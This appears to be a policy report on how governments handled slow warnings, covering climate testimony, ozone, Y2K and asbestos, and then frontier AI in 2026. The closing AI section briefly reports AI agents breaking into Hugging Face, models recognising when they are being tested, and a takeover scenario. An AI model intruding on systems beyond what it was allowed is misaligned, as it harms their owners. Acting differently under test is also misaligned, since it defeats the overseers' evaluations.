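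The next register came out in July 2026 with seven new risks, including interference in elections and cyberattacks on data centres and water companies. The government did not name loss of control among them. Darren Jones, by then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, presented the update to Parliament. He told MPs that the speed of AI's evolution demanded attention, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*. His published comments on AI were about its use by criminals in cyberattacks and its benefits to the economy.

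The progress report published with the register has one paragraph on AI, which covers jobs, cyberattacks, deepfakes and social trust. In it, the Cabinet Office writes that the government continues "to explore the challenges". The report's list of progress in assessing risks has three entries, and only one concerns a slow-onset risk, the collapse of ecosystems. Officials are also reviewing how they assess acute risks and may consider several scenarios for each one, with changes due from 2027. Using several scenarios could help them cover dangers that don't fit a single worst case, but it would not lengthen the planning period.

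### Hansen's testimony, 1989

A warning can drop out of a planning system without anyone deciding to remove it, but someone has to decide to edit it. Enough records remain from the American cases to identify who changed what.

Hansen was due to testify to a Senate subcommittee on Monday 8 May 1989. He had sent his written statement to his employer, NASA, a few days earlier, and on the Friday before the hearing headquarters faxed him three changes from the budget office. Hansen (2024) quotes them in *Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger*, a draft chapter of his memoirs. The first was a new paragraph, written as if by Hansen himself, describing the projected changes in drought, storms and temperature as "estimates from evolving computer models and not as reliable predictions". This contradicted his main argument that some broad conclusions would survive however much the models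 improved.

The second change was to add a statement that the relative contributions of nature and human activity were scientifically unknown. When Hansen objected, the office agreed only to exempt CFCs, industrial gases that damage the ozone layer and have no natural source.

The third changed his remarks on policy. Hansen had written that many ways of slowing the growth of carbon dioxide would make economic and environmental sense even without a greenhouse effect. In the new version, any such policy *should* make sense without one. This turned his encouraging observation into a condition, under which the government would not act for the sake of the climate alone.

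Marlin Fitzwater, the White House spokesman, said officials had made the changes only to show that not all scientists agreed with Hansen and that the administration had not yet decided which view to accept. Another witness, Jerry Mahlman, did disagree with Hansen about droughts. He put the chance that they would become more extensive in the middle of continents at about two in three, and Hansen thought it much higher. The Christian Science Monitor editorial *Stop Playing Global-Warming Word Games* found Hansen more certain than the science allowed but still blamed the budget office for giving him words he didn't believe.

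The editorial seems right. Hansen had already explained in his statement that it represented his own scientific conclusions, not NASA policy or a scientific consensus. If the White House wanted senators to hear another view, it could have sent someone who held it. At the hearing, Hansen (1989, *Climate Surprises*) similarly told senators that he accepted review of statements about policy but objected to "being forced to alter the science". He was also more measured there than in his memoir, conceding that the changes were few and that the sentence on natural causes was technically correct.

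The budget office had Hansen's full text before editing it, so the changes did not keep his views from everyone in the White House. The documents don't show whether President Bush read either version. Congress also learned of Hansen's views, because he told Senator Al Gore's office which passage to ask about and Gore raised it at the hearing. The dispute was on the evening news, and Hansen later regretted that it had overshadowed what he had to say about droughts and storms.

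### Schoonover's testimony, 2019

Thirty years later the White House kept a similar statement out of the record. Schoonover was one of three intelligence officials due to speak to the House Intelligence Committee on 5 June 2019. The National Security Council staff, the budget office and the White House Office of Legislative Affairs all objected to parts of his text. In one passage that drew attention, he judged that there were few plausible futures without significant and "possibly catastrophic" harm from climate change.

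The copy with reviewers' comments in the margin survives. Some comments were ordinary editing. One National Security Council reviewer couldn't tell whether Schoonover meant that climate change would cause instability or only add to it, and another comment asked for the source of a chart. Others attacked the text as a whole. A reviewer called it "climate alarm propaganda" and wrote that a consensus in peer-reviewed literature "has nothing to do with truth". Legislative affairs staff wanted to cut sections that did not directly address the subject of the hearing, which would have removed much of the climate science.

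Schoonover's bureau refused to make the changes, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Testimony on climate raises fuss* (2019). The Office of Legislative Affairs then decided that he could speak but not submit his written statement. According to an internal email of 4 June, this was because the science did not match the administration's views. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House blocked intelligence aide’s written testimony on climate change* (2019) cites anonymous officials who gave much the same explanation. Publicly, a White House spokesman said only that the administration did not comment on internal policy reviews.

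Schoonover told the committee that the Earth was "unequivocally" warming, but the committee received written statements only from the other two witnesses. A newspaper soon obtained his twelve-page statement. Six days after the hearing, Pingree (2019), a Democratic congresswoman, complained in the Congressional Record about the decision to block it. Schoonover resigned, and Eos' *Trump Administration Suppressed Science, Climate Analyst Charges* reports that he later argued that suppressing scientific information weakens national security.

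Senior staff had again seen everything. One of the critics was William Happer, a senior director at the National Security Council who was trying to set up a federal panel to challenge the scientific consensus. These documents don't show whether President Trump read the statement, but he had publicly rejected its main claims, so reading it might not have changed his mind.

### Australia and the British ecosystem assessment

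Australia's government has withheld an entire assessment of the security risks of climate change. After winning the 2022 election, Anthony Albanese's Labor government requested the assessment from the Office of National Intelligence, which advises the prime minister, and received it that year. Ministers have declined to publish it, citing national security, despite requests from retired military leaders and opposition senators. The full warning reached senior decision-makers because the government had asked for it, but the public can't tell how serious the findings were or whether the government's policies match them.

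In the British case, the government published a security assessment of global biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse in January 2026. Newspapers reported that the prime minister's office had stopped a launch planned for the previous autumn because the findings seemed too negative, and that the published text was shorter than the original. If those reports are right, people close to the prime minister knew the findings before the public did, and the delay had more to do with politics than with protecting sources. The Cabinet Office's progress report describes the assessment as a joint product of scientific evidence, expert judgement and national security analysis, and does not mention a delay.

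Publication has had at least one visible result. The government has commissioned a three-year research programme on early warning signs and on how damage to ecosystems could affect British security and prosperity. American presidents also responded to carbon dioxide with more research, but a programme that looks for warning signs could at least help ministers judge when to do more.

### Does confidentiality make advice franker?

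The usual argument for confidentiality is that officials speak more freely when they don't expect their words to be published. If they fear publication, analysts may hedge every sentence and ministers may stop asking for bad news in writing. British freedom of information law therefore lets departments withhold material if publishing it would inhibit "free and frank" advice. Intelligence agencies may also need confidentiality to protect a source or to write bluntly about a friendly government's weakness.

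Some of the evidence suggests that confidentiality encourages candour. Moynihan's private memo of 1969 was far more vivid than anything Johnson's scientists had published. The reviewers of Schoonover's statement, who rejected the science, were frank too. One wrote that he was embarrassed to have it go out on behalf of the executive branch, a comment he might not have published. But confidentiality also spared the reviewers from having to defend their comments to other scientists.

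The argument doesn't justify what happened to Hansen or Schoonover. The reasons given were consistency with policy and, in Hansen's case, disagreement among scientists. Both men wrote for Congress and expected the public to read their words, so there was no private advice to protect, and secrecy protected the people who edited those words more than the advisers.

The argument for secrecy fits Australia much better, because publishing an assessment of which neighbouring states might fail under drought could do real diplomatic harm. That risk justifies removing certain passages, but Britain has shown that a government can publish most of such a document. The Cabinet Office's 2023 risk register followed the structure of the classified assessment and left out highly sensitive information in only a few cases. Readers of a public version can't check whether officials removed a passage because it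 was dangerous or because it was awkward, but an independent reviewer with access to both versions could.

As far as the evidence shows, senior officials or their staff had access to the full warning in all four cases, but legislators or the public did not. Withholding the warning made inaction easier to defend, because fewer people outside government could compare what ministers had read with what they did.

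## Why did some slow warnings lead to action?

In June 1987 President Reagan approved a plan to halve the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. He did so because most scientists expected CFCs to gradually deplete the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Four years earlier his science adviser had called a report on global warming unnecessarily alarmist. Reagan disliked regulation in both years, so that dislike alone can't explain the different responses.

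Several other explanations are plausible. Scientists may have agreed on a single assessment, something visible may have happened, or a senior official may have taken up the problem personally. There may also have been a known deadline, a cheap substitute or only a few producers to deal with. Two more cases help to test these explanations: the year-2000 computer fault, which governments spent heavily to repair, and asbestos, which Britain banned a century after its factory inspectors first reported the danger.

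### Ozone, from 1974 to the Antarctic hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper warning that CFCs could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. The gases are too stable to break down near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom removes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react again, destroying thousands of ozone molecules in this way. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss, so the warning was based on theory, like the 1965 warning about global warming.

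The United States acted quickly on the easiest part, banning most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued. Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist, recalled in an interview published by Gibson (2015) that six or seven bodies had assessed the science within about two years, among them NASA, the European Community and the British government. Companies and others focused on the differences between the reports, so Watson worked with scientists abroad towards one international assessment. The three-volume assessment, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, appears beside the Vienna Convention of the same year in the chronology kept by NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency. A single assessment made it harder for an official to pick the more comfortable of two reports, as Reagan's science adviser had done in 1983.

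The Vienna Convention provided only for research, monitoring and cooperation. According to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, many people were disappointed that it had no controls, but the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, which British scientists reported in May 1985, spurred governments to add them two years later.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, remembered the hole's influence differently. He told the Senate that most scientists had treated it as an anomaly during the talks, because it didn't fit their models and might have had natural causes (Benedick, 2005). At existing emissions, the models predicted no global depletion for at least twenty years, and the few ground-level measurements of ultraviolet light showed a decrease. Benedick may have enjoyed stressing how much the diplomats achieved on thin evidence, but he saw the talks firsthand. The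 hole could still have alarmed voters and politicians, who had less reason than scientists to care whether it matched a model.

The industry also changed its position in September 1986, when a manufacturers' lobby group and DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favour of limits. The Option Space, a newsletter about AI and geopolitics, attributes this to DuPont having already developed profitable alternatives. That is probably too strong. A few months earlier, manufacturers had said only that safe substitutes might be possible if the price were high enough, and in 1987 Reagan's staff still knew of no substitute for some military uses. The companies could expect a market for new chemicals, but they didn't yet have a full range of substitutes to sell.

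### The fight inside Reagan's cabinet

The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) traces the next stage through declassified papers. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed cutting CFCs by as much as 95%. Because a treaty would require new rules at home, the proposal also had to go through the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee under Attorney General Edwin Meese. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the opponents there. In February 1987 Paul Gigot, who was working for the council, reopened the question despite the agreed assessment, asking whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a cut.

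In May the Council of Economic Advisers, a small group of economists in the president's office, estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would avoid about 992,900 American deaths, and that the benefits would be roughly a hundred times the costs. A further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives and also seemed worthwhile. These figures were much less certain than their precision suggests, because they relied on EPA projections that ran to 2165. But they expressed the danger in terms that a cabinet arguing about costs could use, and Press's page to Carter had contained nothing similar.

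The economists were also convincing because they had started as sceptics. In talking points for a meeting with Reagan, the Council of Economic Advisers' *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) compares environmentalists to the boy who cried wolf, then recommends a strong treaty. Meyer found that leaders look for what a warner stands to gain, and these economists had no obvious reason to want another regulation.

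Reagan couldn't avoid regulating CFCs by refusing a treaty. The Senate had called for an automatic 50% cut, and the State Department expected that without an agreement the courts would force the EPA to restrict CFCs in the United States alone. American firms would then bear the cost while their foreign competitors did not. No president had faced a similar threat over carbon dioxide.

Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to Meese urging him to take the matter to the president without delay. Meese replied the next day that he wanted to hear from every cabinet member with an interest. Schlesinger, by contrast, had advised Carter in 1977 to stay out of the carbon dioxide problem. Reagan met the council on 18 June and wrote in his diary that he didn't yet have the answers.

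The Domestic Policy Council sent Reagan a memo with ten questions, showing which agencies supported each option. The agencies disagreed on five. The hardest was whether the further 30% cut should take effect automatically. Only the EPA and the State Department said yes. Six agencies wanted the treaty's members to vote on it first, and three, including the president's own science office, didn't want to schedule it at all. A stamp shows that Reagan saw the memo on 24 June. On all five disputed questions, he initialed the option that the EPA and the State Department preferred.

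His instructions to the negotiators, which the White House (1987) issued the next day, called for countries to freeze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels, cut them by 20% about four years after the treaty took effect, and cut a further 30% about four years after that. To deal with uncertain science, the plan had scientists review the evidence before each cut, but the cut would go ahead unless two-thirds of the members voted to stop it. Doing nothing would therefore lead to the next cut, whereas under most environmental proposals it preserves the status quo.

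None of the papers explains why Reagan made up his mind between 18 and 24 June. Benedick gave most of the credit to Shultz's personal intervention, and the National Security Archive thinks the economists' study must also have played a major part. The Iran-Contra hearings had left conservatives in the administration weak that month. Reagan had also had skin cancers removed in 1985 and 1987, and TIME reports that Shultz thought this might have helped him see the point. Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA, told the magazine that in his experience Reagan was supportive of environmental issues, especially when it became clear that businesses were in favour and that there was a market for alternatives to CFCs. The documentary evidence is strongest for the influence of Shultz and the economists, but the decision may have required several of these factors.

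Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, largely on American terms. An international assessment in 2022 found the ozone layer on track to recover within decades.

### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon developed a theory of why governments ignore a proposal for years and then adopt it in a few months. He described three "streams" that usually run separately. In the problem stream, people conclude from events or statistics that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists work out solutions, often long before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and the positions of interest groups. When all three come together, a "policy window" opens for a short time. A proposal can then be adopted with the help of a "policy entrepreneur", someone willing to put effort and reputation into it.

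The Antarctic hole had made ozone loss vivid to the public by 1985. Diplomats had the Vienna Convention as a basis for negotiation, and by spring 1987 they had a draft with a schedule for cutting ozone-depleting chemicals. Political support grew when manufacturers dropped their opposition and the US Senate demanded action. The Option Space names Shultz as a policy entrepreneur, along with Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme, who brokered compromises between governments. A proposal for large cuts in 1983 would have faced a hostile industry and had no treaty to build on.

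The 1988 heatwave drew attention to global warming when nobody had a ready replacement for coal and oil. A dramatic event isn't enough to produce action without a solution and an institution to advance it. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in 1986, governments agreed two binding conventions within five months, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts and lawyers who could draft them. Fukushima received the same top severity rating in 2011 but led only to a non-binding plan.

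Kingdon's theory is much better at describing a policy window afterwards than at predicting one. If Reagan had sided with Hodel, a historian could just as easily have said that the politics weren't ready. People who want a government to act on a slow danger should still follow the theory's practical advice and have a workable proposal ready before the public becomes interested.

### The year-2000 fault

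Early programmers saved expensive computer memory by recording years with two digits, so some programs would read 2000 as 1900. The fault spread gradually as organisations built new systems on old ones, but everyone knew the date when it would matter most.

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had written to Nixon's aide about carbon dioxide in 1969, was by then a senator for New York. On 31 July 1996 he sent President Bill Clinton a letter with a study by the Congressional Research Service. He asked Clinton to appoint an aide to make sure federal agencies fixed their computers by the start of 1999, and suggested the military might take charge. This request was far more practical than his 1969 proposal for a monitoring system, because it gave the president a job to assign and a deadline.

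Even so, Clinton took eighteen months to appoint a coordinator. In February 1998 he set up a council on the Year 2000 computer problem under John Koskinen, a former deputy director of the White House budget office, who had less than two years left. American government and business spent about $100 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong when the date came. In the most serious American failure, the government temporarily lost the ability to process data from some spy satellites.

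People soon asked whether the repairs had been necessary. Italy and South Korea had spent much less and also had few failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin later argued that many organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke. Defenders of the repairs replied that countries that started late relied less on old computer systems and could use software that suppliers had already corrected for others. A special Senate committee concluded in February 2000 that the work had averted a crisis.

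Both sides of the dispute over Y2K repairs may be partly right. Engineers found real faults in banking and government systems, where waiting for a failure would have been reckless, but those faults don't justify checking every office machine. The dispute is hard to settle because the repairs removed most of the evidence of what would have happened without them. Scientists can still measure CFCs in the air and calculate what higher levels would have done, but nobody kept an unrepaired banking system running for comparison.

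### Asbestos, from 1898 to 1999

Asbestos is a fire-resistant mineral used in cloth and insulation. In the factory inspectors' annual report for 1898, Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women inspectors, described its dust as sharp, jagged and harmful to breathe. Policymakers and politicians received these reports. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), write that the authorities ignored the women inspectors' observations, though nobody had refuted them.

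In 1906 Montague Murray, a London doctor, told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Nobody checked the patient's claim. Murray added that factories were now doing more to control dust, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

*Too little, too late?* (Bartrip, 1998) argues that this account relies on hindsight. The 1899 report had fewer than six lines on asbestos in its 536 pages. Standard textbooks on lung disease didn't mention it, the British industry employed fewer than 4,000 people in 1921, and doctors easily mistook asbestosis for tuberculosis. Sick workers also left the factories, so inspectors no longer saw them. A minister who read every report would have had little reason to pick out asbestos from the many other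 hazards.

Bartrip's defence is fairly convincing for the first thirty years. Glasgow's medical officer reported a suspicious case in February 1928, and the inspectorate began an inquiry the next month. Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, examined 363 workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter of them and in 66% of those with at least twenty years in the industry. The chief inspector told the Home Secretary in March 1930 that the findings were of great scientific value, and the government introduced dust rules in 1931.

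Britain's later handling of asbestos was poor even judged by what was known at the time. The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, after the company's directors had tried to suppress his findings. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. They found earlier exposure in 45 of 47 cases, including people who had played on waste dumps as children. When the British government set new dust limits in 1969, it took neither cancer into account.

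These diseases can appear ten to forty years after exposure, so the evidence always looked out of date. By the time they appear, the factory may have become cleaner. A company can then blame the deaths on earlier, worse conditions, and nobody can prove otherwise for another few decades. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Murray had offered a version of the argument in 1906, and others repeated it for most of the century.

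Britain was slow to control asbestos even though alternatives were available. Many American oil refineries were using mineral wool insulation in the 1940s and 1950s, and substitutes existed for most uses of asbestos by the 1970s. Industry cartels slowed their spread, and asbestos stayed cheap because its price didn't include the cost of the illness it caused. In 1982 a television documentary about Alice Jefferson, who had developed mesothelioma after working for a few months at a Yorkshire factory, finally led the government to tighten controls. It adopted a complete ban in 1998, which took effect in 1999.

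### What the "Late lessons" volumes found

The asbestos chapter was one of fourteen case studies in the 2001 volume, and the European Environment Agency, a European Union body, published more in a second volume in 2013. In the second volume's conclusions, the agency blames much of the delay on short-term thinking in politics and finance. Government institutions tend to favour the status quo, and departments still don't coordinate well. Scientists add to the delay when they require as much evidence for a warning as they would to establish a cause, although less evidence can justify a precaution. People who gave early warnings often suffered for it, for instance by losing research money or being moved to other work.

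In *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?*, Le Menestrel and Rode reviewed the companies' behaviour for the 2013 volume. In virtually every case, the company expected to make money by carrying on, and other people bore the harm. Companies could also influence the evidence. For more than forty years, the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors funded and conducted the research on the health effects of lead in petrol. Industries that stood to lose from a hazard behaved differently. Oyster growers at Arcachon in France, for example, strongly supported limits on a toxic boat paint. Le Menestrel and Rode also warn that blaming companies with hindsight can obscure the mixed motives their managers had at the time.

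General lessons drawn from these volumes are open to question because their editors mostly chose cases already known to have ended badly. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that most were "false negatives", meaning that early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. Its advisers on the choice of cases for the 2013 volume included members of the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy co-founded by Irving Selikoff, whose research helped establish the dangers of asbestos. David Gee, who co-wrote the asbestos chapter, had visited British asbestos plants as a trade union safety adviser. These people knew the subject well but were unlikely to choose a neutral sample.

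Studying only failures can show how delay happens, but not what distinguishes failures from successes. DuPont, which made CFCs, wanted profits as much as any asbestos manufacturer did, so the profit motive alone can't explain why the warning about CFCs succeeded and the one about asbestos didn't. The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, does include CFCs, and in 2013 the agency reviewed alleged false alarms to try to answer part of the objection that it had collected failures. But it didn't search similarly for dangers that governments had dealt with early, which are harder to find because they leave few victims.

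### Four cases against six explanations

| | Ozone | Year-2000 fault | Asbestos in Britain | Carbon dioxide in the US, to 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Binding cuts after 13 years | Repairs finished largely on time | Weak rules after 33 years, ban after a century | Treaty without binding limits |
| One agreed assessment | Yes, by 1985 | No, but wide agreement that the fault existed | For lung scarring, from 1930 | From 1990; rival reports in 1983 |
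| Visible event | Antarctic hole, cause then uncertain | None before the deadline | Individual deaths; documentary in 1982 | Heatwave and drought in 1988 |
| Known deadline | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cheap substitute | Expected, not yet complete | Repair possible but expensive | Yes, for most uses by the 1970s | No |
| Few producers | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Senior official in charge | Shultz, with Thomas | Koskinen, from 1998 | None who kept hold of it | None with power over energy |

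Four cases can't establish what causes governments to act. If each of the six explanations is either present or absent, there are 64 combinations, and the table covers four. Some entries also depend on judgement, and anyone filling in the table already knows how each case ended.

The cases are more useful for ruling out explanations. Governments can act without a deadline, as they did on ozone. Having substitutes and only a few producers isn't enough to bring about action, because asbestos had both. In its 2001 conclusions, the European Environment Agency lists asbestos and CFCs as technological "monopolies" and recommends having fewer of them. A few powerful firms can block regulation for decades, but if they change their minds, as the CFC makers did, most of the opposition disappears at once. Because only a few countries produced CFCs, a treaty was also easier to design, though the White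 House's *Stratospheric Ozone Decision Memorandum* (1987) warned Reagan that a few countries staying out could undermine the others' efforts.

The cases also differ in who stood to lose from inaction, which the table doesn't show. A bank that ignored the year-2000 fault risked errors in its own accounts, and American CFC makers risked facing domestic rules that their foreign rivals would escape. Most of the harm from asbestos fell on workers and their families rather than the companies, and most of the harm from burning coal falls on strangers and later generations.

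A senior official took charge in both successes and in neither of the other cases. That may explain the successes, but ambitious officials may also prefer problems they think they can solve. Shultz had a draft treaty and an industry that had accepted limits, and Koskinen had a technical fault that engineers knew how to repair. An official who took charge of carbon dioxide in 1977 would have had to change the country's energy supply. Shultz still seems to have made a difference, because in June 1987 most of the agencies involved opposed the automatic second cut and Reagan had not made up his mind.

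## How have warnings about frontier AI reached governments?

Warnings about frontier AI have reached governments by the same three routes as the warning about carbon dioxide, but in about three years instead of thirty. Unlike Revelle and Hansen, who didn't run oil companies, many of the people who warn governments about AI build it for a living.

### The years before Mythos

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence statement about extinction that ControlAI later showed to British lawmakers. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had met all three the week before. In June he announced the summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park that November. The governments that attended, including those of the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models might cause catastrophic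 harm.

Two days before the summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. He could do so without Congress because Biden had issued the order without a new law.

The warnings still reached the new administration. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a *New York Times* columnist that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario published the month before by the former OpenAI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues. In it, AI systems take over AI research and people may lose control of them. Vance wondered whether China would stop if the United States did, a point that others in the administration often made in 2026.

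### How officials learned about Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to only a few dozen companies so they could fix important software before similar models became widely available.

Senior officials apparently heard about Mythos before the public did. Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with the government. Mint's *Bessent, Powell warn bank CEOs about Anthropic's new ‘Mythos’ AI model* cites a Reuters source who said the company had briefed senior officials before the release, and Fox News' *Bessent, Powell summon Wall Street CEOs for emergency meeting* has a similar account from someone close to Anthropic. The company had an interest in looking responsible, but the speed of the government's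 reaction suggests that the briefings took place.

On 7 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met at the Treasury with the heads of the largest American banks, most of whom were already in Washington. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs* lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. The officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were defending their systems, according to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* (2026).

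Anthropic was an unlikely messenger because it was fighting the administration in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had done so after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Meyer's effective warners were trusted by the people they warned and broadly shared their politics, but Anthropic had little trust or political common ground at the Pentagon. Its claim was easy to check, though, since anyone with access could run the model on a piece of software and see what it found. The danger also clearly fell within Bessent's job, and the banks stood to lose money if they ignored it.

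American intelligence agencies then tested Mythos on the government's own computers. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos had broken into nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency. In *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, Finley (2026) reports a milder account from an unnamed official, who said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which doesn't mean that it could exploit them in that time. Either the official was playing down the result, or a finding that Mythos had identified weaknesses turned into a claim that it had broken in as it passed from the testers to the senator.

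The warning also spread more widely than access to the model. According to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), the Federal Reserve helped to alert the banks but had no access to Mythos itself for at least three months afterwards. Other institutions spent that time patching their systems.

In June Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to a month before release. Ten days later the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had wanted officials to take its model seriously, but according to the Associated Press, it said the concern behind this order did not justify it. The company disabled both models for all its customers in order to comply, the news agency reported. More than a hundred cybersecurity experts and executives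 asked the government to lift the order, arguing that Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so.

Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), citing unnamed insiders, describes days of round-the-clock alarm among senior officials over the AI model Mythos. That account is second-hand, but Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, similarly said in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* that the model's release had "spooked the federal government". The same article reports that during Trump's visit to Beijing that spring, after the Mythos announcement, his administration signalled interest in negotiating limits on AI with China.

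### A letter, a resignation and an essay

In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the United States government to set up international safeguards that would let countries slow automated AI research together. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz call the letter a deliberate echo of Albert Einstein's letter to Franklin Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, and describe almost no substantive response from Washington by mid-September.

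Einstein's letter, by contrast, was private. An economist who knew Roosevelt took it to the White House in October 1939 and explained it to him in person, and Roosevelt set up a committee within days. The employees addressed a whole government in public, so no particular official had to answer them.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on social media that he had quit Anthropic after four months. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 150 million views within the week, according to the Los Angeles Times. Several of his former colleagues publicly backed him, including Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems act as people intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%.

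Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that by 11 September, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill that would require developers to ensure that people could shut down their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning systems smarter than the most intelligent people. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

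Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal story, quotes a policy adviser who thought Coxon's warning was the first that most politicians had heard from a researcher. They had earlier chances to hear one, since Yoshua Bengio testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 and hundreds of researchers signed the extinction statement. But Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left the company, so politicians who usually ask what someone giving a warning stands to gain could see that he was losing money.

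Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the commerce committee, said on television that week that AI was "scary stuff", but he and the White House adviser David Sacks also shared posts questioning whether Coxon was working with nonprofits that donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, blamed the cybersecurity industry for the new fears. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, partly so that their own staff would not have to study the subject.

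Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September that called for AI development to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, agreed within hours. This looks a little like the CFC makers' change of position in 1986, but the AI companies were less united. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and others have publicly welcomed oversight while at times privately warning against rules they consider too burdensome. The CFC makers could also support a treaty that was already being negotiated, whereas in September 2026 governments had no draft agreement on AI to sign.

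### What Congress asked to hear

On 14 September Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, China's access to advanced chips and AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure. In most of the earlier cases an expert had to reach an official, whereas Schumer was asking for a warning that he thought the executive branch was withholding. The Los Angeles Times reports that the details of the new system for reviewing models were classified, so most senators could not judge how well it worked.

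Two days later, Geoffrey Hinton privately briefed members of Congress at Sanders's invitation. Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work that underlies modern AI. Before the briefing, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed two other speakers: the physicist Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton said "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026).

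The people who most needed persuading mostly stayed away. *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Fourlis, 2026) reports that only one Republican senator came and that nobody kept a transcript. Sanders said afterwards that he sensed growing urgency among members of Congress (Cumhuriyet, *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*). He had organised the event and already wanted a ban, so his impression is weak evidence of what undecided members thought. Hinton repeated his main points to reporters on the way out, so the meeting wasn't very private.

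Kokotajlo, whose scenario Vance had read the year before, testified on 30 September at a public, filmed hearing of Hawley's subcommittee. He estimated a chance of about 50% that AI companies will fully automate their own research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He argued that people would then depend on explanations written by AI systems to understand what those systems were doing. He also expected tests of whether a model behaves well to become less informative, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

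Kokotajlo asked the government to require far more openness from AI companies and to push them to spend less of their computing power on AI research, perhaps 10% instead of the roughly half that he said OpenAI and Anthropic spend now. Unlike Press, who had asked Carter for research and a place in long-term planning, Kokotajlo named a quantity, a direction and the firms concerned, which makes it easy to check later whether anyone has done what he asked.

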